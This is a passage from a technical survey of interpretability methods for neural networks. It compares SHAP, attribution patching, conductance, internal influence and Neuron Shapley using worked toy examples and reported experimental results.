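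The average output is 1.5. It becomes 1 when only x₁ is known and 0.5 when only x₂ is known. Adding x₁ lowers the value by 0.5 if it comes first and raises it by 0.5 if it comes second, so its score, the average of the two changes, is 0. Adding x₂ lowers the value by 1 if it comes first and does nothing if it comes second.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) objects to Shapley values because they can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, as in this example. The scores here correctly measure how features affect the average output, but it would be a mistake to use them to judge which features guarantee or reverse this prediction.

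Mothilal and colleagues tested how often this matters, using 200 cases from each of three public datasets on income or credit. To measure necessity, they tried to reverse each decision by changing only the first, second or third feature in LIME's or SHAP's ranking. To measure sufficiency, they kept that feature fixed and tried to reverse the decision by changing the others.

In the German-Credit dataset, which has 20 features, none of the three top-ranked features had a necessity above 50%, and necessity was often below 30%. Changing features outside the top three could almost always reverse the decision. Sufficiency was close to zero in this dataset and in the income dataset. The clearest example of a dominant feature was loan grade in the LendingClub data, which LIME ranked first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. Changing LIME's top feature could almost always reverse the decision, but its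 sufficiency was below 20% with the main search method.

These tests are hard to pass, since changing 17 features can naturally reverse more decisions than changing one, and keeping a single feature fixed rarely prevents changes to the other 19 from reversing a decision. Higher-ranked features were generally more necessary than lower-ranked ones, so the rankings were informative. But in a hospital dataset with over 200 features, changing LIME's third-ranked feature reversed more decisions than changing its first. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) also found that LIME and SHAP rankings sometimes didn't match the order of necessity or sufficiency in data on drilling prospects.

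### Attribution patching

Measuring interventions directly is expensive in a large network, because activation patching needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates the effects from gradients:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

Here a is the component's activation in the current run, a′ is its activation in the other run, and m is the output measure. The derivative measures how sensitive m is to a small change in a. One run on each prompt and a single backward pass are enough to estimate the effects of all components. Node attribution patching scores the components, while edge attribution patching, from *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), scores the connections between them.

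This first-order estimate extends the current slope in a straight line. In the toy classifier, if m is the probability of a positive review, copying the negation neuron's activation from "not good" into "good" lowers m by 61 percentage points, from 88% to 27%. The estimated fall is only 31 points, because the probability curve is fairly flat near 88%. Copying the activation from "good" into "not good" raises m by 61 points, and the estimate is close, at 59.

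One remedy is to measure the slope at several places. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes variants based on integrated gradients, which average the gradients along a path between the two runs. One version moves the input gradually from one prompt to the other. Another moves the activations instead, which takes more runs because it treats each layer separately.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output and divides it among the components of each earlier layer according to fixed rules. RelP needs no more runs than ordinary attribution patching. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which also accounts for how the slope changes.

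Estimating the effect of a single patch more accurately can't solve the problem of redundant units. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) finds an example in attention heads. A head gives each token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If two tokens carry the same information, lowering one token's score shifts weight to the other, and the head's output barely changes. The gradient is then close to zero for both scores, even if the information is essential. The paper's method, GIM, adjusts the gradients to approximate the effect of changing several scores at once.

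### Tests against measured interventions

There are two ways to test these estimates, and they may favour different methods. The first compares each component's estimated effect with its measured effect. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did this on a task of choosing between names, using the outputs of GPT-2 Large's multilayer perceptrons, the blocks of neurons between its attention layers. The correlation with the effects measured by activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. This is one of RelP's most favourable results, but it shows that attribution patching can be almost useless for some components.

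The second test asks whether the highest-scoring parts work together as a circuit, a part of the network that can perform the task without the rest. Mueller and colleagues keep the top-scoring edges (connections between components), replace the activations carried by all the others with those from another input, and calculate

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is a difference between two logits, C is the circuit, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with everything replaced. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 has the same logit difference as the full network. Their main error score is the average distance from 1 across circuits of many sizes, so 0 is the best result.

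| Method | GPT-2 Small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Same, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Same, integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

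For the Qwen model, exact patching did much worse than the estimates meant to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. It also measures each edge separately, while the benchmark replaces many at once. If either of two edges is enough to preserve the model's behavior, exact patching gives both a score near zero. A circuit built by ranking edges by these scores may then leave out both.

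They also used a small model trained to contain a known circuit. A randomly chosen edge from the circuit ranked above a randomly chosen edge outside it 81% of the time with integrated gradients over activations, but only 28% with exact patching. Noise from a small sample can't easily explain the 28%, because it would push the figure towards 50%, not below it.

The benchmark's scores also depend on the replacement activations. In GPT-2, edge attribution patching had an error of 0.03 when it used activations from the paired prompts, but 0.29 when it used average activations. The evaluation uses the paired prompts, so it favours methods that do the same. The GIM paper reports the best results on the circuit track at the time.

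Researchers often combine the two approaches. They rank edges with a fast attribution method, then confirm the best candidates by patching or ablation, according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods for language models. Testing only the candidates can't reveal a component that the ranking missed. To check for missed components, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend noising everything outside the proposed circuit at once, over a wide range of prompts, and seeing whether the behaviour persists.

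## Treating a hidden layer as if it were the input

The simplest way to score neurons with SHAP is to cut the network in two at a hidden layer and treat that layer as the input. The argument has three premises:

1. A network can be cut at a layer into a first part that produces a list of activations, a, and a second part, g, that turns a into the output.
2. SHAP needs only a function, a point to explain and a baseline.
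3. Activations can have a baseline, such as their values on another input.

SHAP should therefore be able to divide the output g(a) among the neurons. In the toy classifier, g is 2h₁ − 3h₂. For "not good", with a baseline of 0, the approval neuron scores 2 and the negation neuron −3.

The second premise is the easiest to accept. Lundberg and Lee allow any rule that turns a list of ones and zeros into an input for the model, and such a rule can produce activations instead of pixels. The axioms and the uniqueness theorem then hold for g. Conditional SHAP also requires the joint distribution of the activations, which the premise does not include.

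*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, a property it calls implementation invariance. Neuron scores can't satisfy this requirement because they explain g rather than the whole network, and two such networks may have entirely different neurons. Failing it is not a defect if the aim is to find out how a particular network computes its output.

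### Information that goes around the layer

The first premise is false for many modern networks if the cut includes only one layer's neurons. A skip connection carries a layer's input past the layer and adds it to the layer's output. In a language model, later attention heads also bring in information from other tokens. One layer's activations at one token are therefore not enough to compute the output, and the analyst has to decide how to handle the other information it depends on.

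Suppose the output is ReLU(a + s − 1), where a is a neuron's activation and s is a number that a skip connection carries past that neuron. Both a and s are 1 on the input and 0 on the baseline.

| Treatment of s | SHAP score of the neuron |
|---|---|
| keep it at its current value, 1 | 1 |
| keep it at its baseline value, 0 | 0 |
| make it a player too | ½ |

The obvious fix is to widen the cut to include everything that reaches the second part. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) calls such a cut a slice, and one of its proofs uses a slice that contains a single neuron and the network's complete input.

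This makes the premise true again, but some of the players are no longer neurons, and the number of players affects the scores. Suppose the skip connection carries two numbers, s₁ and s₂, and the output is ReLU(a + s₁ + s₂ − 2), where a is the neuron's activation. With all three values at 1, the neuron scores ⅓, but grouping s₁ and s₂ into one player raises its score to ½. SHAP therefore violates Leino and colleagues' requirement that a neuron's score stay the same however we describe the rest of the slice, provided that the neuron's activation and its effect on the output don't change. Even a complete cut leaves out the neurons in every other layer.

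### Activations the network never produces

We can take the baseline activations in the third premise from a real run of the network, but SHAP also needs mixtures in which some neurons have their current activations and others have their baseline activations. The first part of the network may be unable to produce these mixtures.

In the toy classifier, no review activates the negation neuron without the approval neuron. Consider a second network with the same two neurons and an extra term in the logit:

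2h₁ − 3h₂ + 10 · ReLU(h₂ − h₁)

The negation neuron's activation is never larger than the approval neuron's, so the extra term is 0 for every review and the two networks always agree. Their SHAP scores for "not good" don't:

| Neurons present | Original logit | Logit with the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| approval neuron only | 2 | 2 |
| negation neuron only | −3 | 7 |
| both | −1 | −1 |
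| **Score of the approval neuron** | **2** | **−3** |
| **Score of the negation neuron** | **−3** | **2** |

The two neurons have swapped scores because of a state that never occurs.

One reply is that the scores are accurate, because the second network's later part does respond this way. Ablation and patching can create impossible states too. The reply is fair if the scores are meant to describe g, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how the network makes its actual predictions.

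A better reply is to choose the baseline carefully. If the baseline is the review "good" instead of an empty review, the approval neuron has an activation of 1 in every mixture. Every mixture is then a state that real reviews produce, and in both networks the approval neuron gets an attribution of 0 and the negation neuron gets −3. In a layer with thousands of neurons, a closely matched baseline won't always remove the problem, but it should bring the mixtures closer to states that real inputs produce.

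Conditional replacement avoids impossible mixtures of activations if the estimate of the distribution is good. But, as with duplicated inputs, it can give credit to a neuron that the later layers don't use, because that neuron's activation predicts another neuron's.

Li and Cui (2019), in *Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks*, acknowledge a similar difficulty in their method, which passes approximate Shapley values backwards from layer to layer and assumes that activations are independent. If two neurons in successive layers can never be active together, no credit should pass through the pair, but their formula still passes some.

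The second toy network is contrived, and trained networks may behave more sensibly, though training doesn't guarantee it.

### Two neurons, four answers

Even if we accept all three premises, SHAP is only one of several ways to score the neurons. Suppose the second part of a network is

g(a) = max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 2)

and the activations are a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1. With a baseline of 0 for both, the output rises from 0 to 1.

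| Method | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | ⅔ | ⅓ | 1 |
| Gradient times activation | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Loss from ablating the neuron alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Neither neuron can raise the output above 0 alone, so whichever is added second raises it from 0 to 1. Each neuron is second in half the orders, so SHAP gives each a score of 0.5. Ablation measures each neuron's effect only when the other is present, so it attributes the full loss of 1 to each.

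Gradient times activation multiplies each activation by the slope at the current point. Above the threshold, the output rises by 1 for each unit of either activation, so the scores are 1 × 2 and 1 × 1. They add up to 3 because the method applies the same slope down to zero, although the output is flat until the activations add up to 2.

The slope can also be too small. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2, the slope is 0, so x would get no credit for the rise.

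Integrated gradients, their solution, collects the slopes along the whole way from the baseline b to the current point:

IGᵢ = (aᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂aᵢ (b + t(a − b)) dt

In the example, the activations at step t are 2t and t. Their sum passes 2 at t = ⅔, so both slopes are 0 for the first two thirds of the path and 1 for the last third. During that last third, neuron 1 rises by ⅔ and neuron 2 by ⅓.

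Shapley values can also produce these numbers. Suppose we split the activations into three units of size 1, two from neuron 1 and one from neuron 2, and treat each unit as a player. The output is above 0 only if all three are present, so each unit gets ⅓ and neuron 1 gets ⅔ in total. As the units get smaller, the result approaches the Aumann–Shapley values used in economics, and integrated gradients apply the same method to a network. SHAP treats each neuron as either fully present or absent, while integrated gradients increase its activation gradually.

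It isn't obvious whether integrated gradients or Shapley values are better. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of 0, integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, the smaller value, while Shapley values give each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective".

Integrated gradients were originally argued to be the only method of their kind that treats symmetric inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the early uniqueness claims about the method. The paper offers four other sets of axioms that do single it out within a class of attribution methods.

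Shapley values and integrated gradients can differ even when the output is 0. Li and Cui give the example of a ReLU whose three inputs contribute −1, 4 and −3 to its sum. A constant of −1 brings the sum to −1, so the ReLU is inactive. With a baseline of 0, the Shapley values are −0.17, 1.33 and −1.17. The integrated gradients are all 0, because the three contributions cancel at every step of the path and the sum stays at −1.

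The Shapley values come from mixtures in which the second input is present without the third. They reflect a real balance between opposing inputs only if the previous layer can produce such mixtures, and otherwise describe a situation that never occurs in the model.

### When the rest of the network is linear

Most of these differences disappear if everything after the layer is a weighted sum. The marginal SHAP score is then the Linear SHAP formula applied to activations:

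φᵢ = wᵢ(aᵢ − E[aᵢ])

Here wᵢ is the weight from neuron i to the output, and E[aᵢ] is the neuron's average activation. Mean ablation gives the same number as the loss from removing the neuron, and so do integrated gradients with the average activations as the baseline.

This is close to what language-model researchers call direct logit attribution. In most language models, each neuron multiplies its activation aᵢ by a fixed list of output weights and adds the result to a running total called the residual stream. The last step of the model turns this total into logits. Combining the neuron's output weights with the last step's weights for a given token gives a single weight wᵢ, and the neuron's direct logit attribution for that token is wᵢaᵢ.

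The SHAP formula differs only in subtracting each neuron's average activation before multiplying by the weight. For "not good" in the toy classifier, wᵢaᵢ is 2 for the approval neuron and −3 for the negation neuron. If the four possible reviews are equally common, the average activations are 0.5 and 0.25, so the SHAP scores are 1 and −2.25. The average matters most for neurons that are always active. A neuron with a weight of 0.5, an activation of 3 and an average of 2.8 contributes 1.5 to the logit, but its SHAP score is only 0.1.

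For a language model, the linear picture is an approximation even at the last layer, because a normalisation step rescales the residual stream before the logits. Researchers usually hold the scale fixed at its current value. The approximation is worse for earlier layers, where a neuron also changes what later layers compute. Direct logit attribution leaves out these indirect effects, while SHAP on the cut network includes them, so the two scores can have opposite signs.

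### Conductance

SHAP on a cut network ignores how the first part produces the activations. Conductance, the measure from Dhamdhere and colleagues, takes it into account. Instead of mixing activations, it gradually blends the input from the baseline to its actual value and follows each neuron along the way. The total conductance of a neuron with activation y is

∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (dy/dt) dt

where F is the network's output and t is the progress of the blend. At each small step, we multiply the output's sensitivity to the neuron by the change in its activation, then add up the results. If nothing bypasses the layer, the conductances of its neurons add up to the total change in the output.

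Dhamdhere and colleagues defined conductance as a sum over all input features, which made it slow to calculate. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, used the chain rule to show that the sum simplifies to the formula above, which they called Neuron Integrated Gradients. Conductance is therefore integrated gradients applied to the hidden layer, along the curve of activations that the blended inputs produce. *Robust Attribution Regularization*, a 2019 paper, also derives integrated gradients for an intermediate layer by following a curve.

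The shape of the curve can reverse the scores. In the example with max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 2), the conductances are ⅔ and ⅓ if both activations rise in proportion. If neuron 1 instead reaches its full activation of 2 halfway through the blend, and neuron 2 only starts to rise after that, the output stays at 0 until neuron 2 rises, so the conductances are 0 and 1. If neuron 2 rises first, they are 1 and 0. SHAP averages the scores from these last two orders, while conductance uses the curve that the first part of the network produces.

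Conductance does avoid the problem with the two toy networks. As the blend moves from an empty review to "not good", the negation neuron's activation stays below the approval neuron's until the end, so the extra term never contributes and the conductances are 2 and −3 in both networks.

The protection is only partial. If the two equal inputs in the earlier example x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂) were neurons, conductance would give them the same extreme scores as marginal SHAP, 11 and −10, because each sensitivity measures the effect of changing one neuron alone, and these two never change separately. The blended inputs can also be unrealistic, since a word is either in a review or not.

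Conductance can give a nonzero score to a neuron that is inactive on both the baseline and the input, whereas SHAP gives such a neuron 0. The conductance score is nonzero if the neuron becomes active partway through the blend and the output is more sensitive to it while its activation rises than while it falls.

### Internal influence

The score that Leino and colleagues define on a slice is the average sensitivity of the output to a neuron, without the change in activation:

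influence of neuron j = E[∂g/∂aⱼ]

The user chooses which inputs to average over, such as a single image, all images of a class, or a path of blended inputs. In the max example, both neurons have an influence of ⅓ with the straight path.

Dhamdhere and colleagues object that internal influence can have the wrong sign. Suppose a neuron computes y = −x and the output equals y. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The neuron's conductance is −1, but its internal influence is +1. Leino and colleagues reply that influence and attribution are different quantities. The output rises by 1 for each extra unit of y, and they see no reason for sensitivities to add up to the change in output. They point out that game theory also has measures of power, such as Banzhaf values, that don't add up to the total.

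The reply is sound, but ranking neurons by sensitivity has a practical weakness. A ranking by internal influence depends partly on the scale of each neuron's activation, as Shrikumar and colleagues also note. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function. The neuron's conductance and SHAP score stay the same, but its internal influence falls to a tenth of what it was.

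### What the experiments found

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared four scores with the effect of ablating one filter at a time. They used 100 images for a version of the Inception network and 100 sentences for the sentiment classifier.

| Score | Correlation with ablation, images | Correlation with ablation, sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
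| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The negative correlation for internal influence fits the objection about signs, because one of the factors that measure leaves out was mostly negative in the sentiment classifier.

Gradient times activation did best, which Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute to the test. Ablating a single filter is much like measuring a slope, which gives an advantage to a score based on the slope. That is a good reason not to call it the best measure of importance in general, but someone who only wants to predict the effect of single ablations should use it, at least in networks like these. The image results also cover only the ten filters with the highest conductance for each image, out of 5,484, so they don't show how well any score works for the rest.

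Ablating several filters gave stronger evidence for conductance. Changing the predicted label required ablating an average of 3.7 of the filters with the highest conductance, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten. Ablating the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the label for only 5 images.

Another test didn't involve ablation. Dhamdhere and colleagues used each score to pick a few filters, then trained a simple classifier on those filters to tell five kinds of image apart. Averaged over four such tasks, the accuracy was:

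| Score used to pick filters | 5 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 47% | 60% |
| Internal influence | 49% | 73% |
| Gradient times activation | 57% | 84% |
| Conductance | 69% | 88% |

A filter can distinguish classes well without the network relying on it, so this is indirect evidence about importance. Each task also had only about 100 test images.

Internal influence did much better in experiments by Leino and colleagues on VGG16, another image network. For each of five classes, they kept only the neurons with the strongest positive and negative influence in a layer of 4,096 and set the rest to zero. The reduced network recognised 71% of chainsaws, compared with 14% for the full network, and 95% of pelicans, compared with 65%. It raised no false alarms. Choosing neurons by their activation helped less, raising recognition to 21% for chainsaws and 79% for pelicans.

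These gains are probably overstated, because Leino and colleagues tried many combinations of neuron counts and kept the ones that recognised the most images. Still, the neurons they chose clearly carried a lot of information about the class. The result may differ from the Inception one because neurons within one layer are more likely to have activations on a similar scale than filters from many layers.

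They also explained the difference between two outputs. For "sports car" minus "convertible", the most influential filter in one layer usually responded to the car's roof.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested groups of neurons in a network that reads handwritten digits. They reset the 10% of a layer's neurons whose activations differed most from baseline, then checked whether those neurons' scores added up to the change in output. DeepLIFT, with its default rules, had an error 8% lower than conductance in the first layer and 43% lower in the second. It took 15 seconds, while conductance took 564. However, DeepLIFT can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. Gradient times the difference from baseline did about as well as conductance in this test, but Shrikumar and colleagues warn against expecting this elsewhere.

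Later researchers applied both measures to language models. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) builds on internal influence to study why BERT fills a gap with "is" rather than "are". *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) uses Neuron Integrated Gradients to find the important neurons in a cross-encoder, a search model that processes a query and a document together.

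Variants of attribution patching also differ in whether they blend inputs or activations. Blending activations did no worse in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, so unrealistic activations evidently didn't badly lower the scores there. But the benchmark also combines activations from different inputs, so its scores may not fully reflect the problems that unrealistic activations cause.

### Hidden layers in the SHAP library and Captum

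The SHAP library supports hidden layers in PyTorch models. Its DeepExplainer, an enhanced version of DeepLIFT, accepts a model and one of its layers, and SHAP's documentation describes the results as approximate SHAP values for that layer's input. To score the neurons that a layer outputs, the user therefore has to name the next layer.

GradientExplainer has the same option. It uses expected gradients, which average integrated gradients over many baselines from a background dataset. According to SHAP's documentation, integrated gradients differ slightly from SHAP values. SHAP's example *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet (PyTorch)* explains a prediction in terms of the network's seventh layer, on the grounds that a layer closer to the output is easier to use than the original image.

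Captum has more methods for hidden layers, including conductance, internal influence, gradient times activation, ablation and layer versions of DeepLIFT. Three details are easy to miss:

- "Neuron Integrated Gradients" in Captum scores input features for their effect on one neuron. The method that Shrikumar and colleagues gave this name is Captum's Layer Conductance.
- For conductance and internal influence, the user sets the baseline at the network's input, and it is zero by default, according to Captum's *Layer Attribution*. A neuron's own baseline is then whatever activation an all-zero input produces, which may not be zero.
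- Layer GradientSHAP multiplies the average slope by the total change in activation, so its scores may not add up. In the max example, if neuron 1 rises fully before neuron 2 starts, both average slopes are ½ and the scores are 1 and ½, although the output rises by only 1.

Captum's two layer methods with SHAP in their names also don't reproduce the Shapley values of ½ and ½ in that example. With a single baseline of 0 and activations that rise in proportion, both give ⅔ and ⅓, apart from sampling noise. Captum lists no layer versions of LIME, Kernel SHAP or Shapley sampling, but a user can write the second part of the network as a separate function and pass it to the ordinary versions. For a layer with thousands of neurons, these have to estimate the scores from a sample of mixtures.

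## Shapley values for neurons across a whole network

Scoring neurons one layer at a time doesn't show how they compare with neurons in other layers. Ghorbani and Zou (2020) also object in *Neuron Shapley* that this approach ignores interactions between layers. They instead treat every neuron in the network as a player in a single game.

The objection is only partly right. SHAP on a cut network runs the later layers on every mixture of activations, so its scores reflect how those layers respond. But it never tests a neuron while neurons in other layers are absent. Researchers still use the layer-by-layer game. For example, *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (2025) uses it to score networks that learn a curve for each connection.

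### A chain of two neurons

Suppose neuron 1 copies the input, neuron 2 copies neuron 1, and the output copies neuron 2. The input is 1 and every baseline is 0, so the output rises from 0 to 1.

If we cut the network after neuron 1, that neuron is the only player and gets a score of 1. If we cut it after neuron 2, neuron 2 also gets 1. The scores from the two layers add up to 2, twice the change in the output.

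Now let both neurons play in one game:

| Neurons present | Output |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| neuron 1 only | 0 |
| neuron 2 only | 0 |
| both | 1 |

The output is 0 with either neuron alone, because the signal stops if neuron 2 is missing, and neuron 2 has only a 0 to copy if neuron 1 is missing. The same is true of two units that are both needed, so each neuron gets ½.

The layer-by-layer scores measure how much of the output passes through each neuron, which is what someone needs to know to predict the effect of an ablation. Here, all of the output passes through each neuron, so ablating either one reduces the output to 0. The scores of ½ divide the output among all the neurons without counting any of it twice, which is useful for someone who wants shares that add up across the network.

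In a single game, each neuron's share shrinks as its chain gets longer, which can distort comparisons. Suppose a third neuron copies the input straight to the output, which is now the sum of neurons 2 and 3. The scores are ½, ½ and 1. Ablating any one of the neurons lowers the output by 1, but neuron 3 ranks first because neurons 1 and 2 split the credit for their path.

The table follows Neuron Shapley in recomputing the activation of each present neuron. If present neurons kept their original activations instead, neuron 2 would get all the credit and neuron 1 would get none.

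### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou's main experiment used Inception-v3, an image network trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. The players were its 17,216 filters, and v(S) was the network's accuracy when only the filters in S were present. Ghorbani and Zou mean-ablated the absent filters to preserve the typical signal that reaches later layers, and they didn't retrain the network.

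The scores are global because v(S) is accuracy. Accuracy is an average over photographs, with each counted as 1 if the network gets it right and 0 if it doesn't. Shapley values are linear, so a filter's global score is the average of its local scores for getting each photograph right. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that hospitals, which often can't share test data, could each calculate the scores on their own cases and share only the results.

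They write that the scores add up to the full network's accuracy. Strictly, the total is that accuracy minus the accuracy with every filter replaced by its average. The difference hardly matters with 1,000 classes, but it can matter with two, because a two-class classifier can be right about half the time by chance.

An exact calculation would require 2¹⁷²¹⁶ sets of filters, a number with more than 5,000 digits. Ghorbani and Zou's estimator uses three shortcuts:

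- Sampling: it uses permutation sampling, but starts from the full network and removes filters instead of adding them.
- Truncation: once accuracy falls below a threshold, it stops and counts the contributions of the remaining filters as zero.
- A bandit algorithm: it keeps a confidence interval for each filter's score, and continues to sample only the filters whose interval contains the 100th-highest score. The name comes from the problem of choosing which slot machine to play next.

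They tested the bandit step on SqueezeNet, a smaller network, where it needed 8.7% as many samples as ordinary permutation sampling. The two methods' scores had a rank correlation of 0.988.

Truncation has a large effect because Inception stops working once about 10% of its filters have been removed at random. In about 90% of orders, a given filter is removed after that point, and its contribution counts as zero. Its score is therefore roughly a tenth of its average effect in a network that has lost up to 10% of its other filters. Small sets of filters, which make up most of the steps in the Shapley formula, add almost nothing to the score.

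The estimates are also better at finding the top filters than at comparing ordinary ones. The algorithm's tolerance was 0.01 percentage points, more than twice the average share of 0.0043 points that comes from dividing an accuracy of 74% among 17,216 filters.

Removing the ten filters with the highest scores reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. Many of the top 100 filters were in the early layers. Judging by the images that activated them most, some responded to simple properties such as vertical stripes, and later ones responded to properties such as how crowded a scene was.

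### Scores for a class, a bias or an attack

Changing the value function changes what the scores explain. To find filters specific to a class, Ghorbani and Zou used the share of that class's images that the network recognised as the value function. They first excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. For carousels, zebras, police vans and dumbbells, removing the top 40 filters sharply reduced recognition of the class with little loss of overall accuracy. This worked better than choosing filters by their weights, their activations or the effect of removing each one alone. The test was small, using 25 images per class to calculate the scores and another 25 to check them.

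Ghorbani and Zou also applied the method to a SqueezeNet model that classified faces as male or female. The model was 98.0% accurate on the celebrity photographs it was developed on, but only 54.7% accurate on Black women in a separate dataset balanced by gender and race. They used accuracy on half of the balanced dataset as v(S) and removed the filters with the most negative scores. On the other half, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 81.9% for Black women and from 84.9% to 91.7% overall. Accuracy on the celebrity photographs fell slightly.

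This is good evidence that some filters were harmful on these faces, because the improvement held on images that hadn't been used to choose the filters. It doesn't show that those filters contain the bias. A simpler change, such as lowering the threshold for classifying a face as female, might also have helped women, and Ghorbani and Zou report no such comparison.

Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters that make Inception vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image that cause a wrong answer. For this, v(S) was the attack's success rate minus the accuracy on normal images. Removing the top 16 filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on normal images fell from 74% to 67%. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows which filters are missing can still design a new attack. The filters' Shapley values for vulnerability had a rank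 correlation of only 0.3 with their values for accuracy, so a filter's importance depends heavily on the chosen measure of performance.

Later researchers have used the scores for other purposes:

- HINT, a 2022 method from Wang, Lee and Qi, scores neurons by their contribution to recognising a concept.
- Khakzar and colleagues (2021) use approximate neuron contributions to select a pathway through the network, then use that pathway to score the input features.
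- Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, decide which filters to freeze so that a network doesn't forget old tasks when it learns new ones. Over ten ImageNet tasks, their accuracy was 41.3%, compared with 40.15% for a method that also stored 20,000 old images.

### Comparison with conductance

Ghorbani and Zou repeated several of their experiments with conductance, which they considered the best earlier measure of a neuron's importance.

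| Test | Neuron Shapley | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters removed to reduce Inception to chance | 30 | about 60 |
| Carousels recognised without the top 10 filters | 20% | 64% |
| Carousels recognised without the top 20 filters | 8% | 40% |
| Face accuracy after repair (84.9% before) | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Filters removed to stop the attack | 16 | 20 |
| Accuracy on normal images after stopping the attack | 67% | 53.2% |
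| Time to score Inception's filters on 100 machines | 21 hours | 19 hours |

Neuron Shapley did better than conductance in every test of importance, and the two methods took about the same time. But the tests favour Neuron Shapley because they remove groups of filters and measure performance, which is also how it calculates its scores, whereas conductance never removes anything. For overall accuracy, Ghorbani and Zou also averaged conductance over only 100 images, while Neuron Shapley drew its batches from 25,000.

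The results are therefore a good reason to use Neuron Shapley to choose which filters to remove. They don't show that it explains a single prediction better than conductance, which was designed for that purpose.

### Multi-perturbation Shapley Analysis

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) applies Multi-perturbation Shapley Analysis (MSA) to a wider range of networks. Researchers proposed MSA in 2004 for both artificial and biological networks. Like Neuron Shapley, it removes units in random orders and averages the effects. The 2025 paper adds a software package and a way to handle outputs with many parts.

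The smallest networks in the study had a single hidden layer of 5 to 200 neurons and classified handwritten digits. Dixit and colleagues trained some of them with regularization, which penalizes large weights, and these networks depended on fewer neurons. In regularized networks with 200 neurons, removing the 40 highest-scoring neurons reduced accuracy to chance, and removing the other 160 had no effect. Without regularization, removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to 50%.

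The size of a neuron's weights sometimes predicted its score poorly. In unregularized networks with about 50 neurons, roughly the minimum for good performance, weight size and score were almost uncorrelated. The correlation was high in regularized networks, especially those trained with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero.

Separate scores for each digit showed which tasks shared neurons. Digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9, relied on similar neurons. Dixit and colleagues also measured how evenly the credit was spread. They squared the scores, divided each square by the total to get shares pᵢ, and calculated

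D = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log N

where N is the number of neurons. D is 1 if every neuron's score has the same size, and 0 if a single neuron has all the credit. It was highest for the digit 9 and lowest for 1, which is little more than a straight line.

The largest model was Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with eight experts in each of its 32 layers. An expert is a block of neurons, and a router sends each token to two of the eight. Dixit and colleagues scored all 256 experts on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities.

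In the first layer, one expert mattered most for every task. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the layer's other seven experts made little difference. In the first six layers, the same experts tended to matter for all tasks. In later layers, only related tasks relied on the same experts.

They then tested the arithmetic scores on a different task, a set of school maths problems of which Mixtral solved about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts reduced accuracy by only 14%, about as much as removing a single high-scoring expert. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. This is stronger evidence than a test on the task used to score the experts, because it shows that the ranking carries over to new problems.

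The third network generated pictures of faces. Its output is an image rather than a single number, so Dixit and colleagues calculated a separate Shapley value for every pixel and colour. They call the resulting map a Shapley Mode. It requires no new theory, since each pixel's value is the payoff of an ordinary game, and no extra runs, since every run of the network produces all the pixels.

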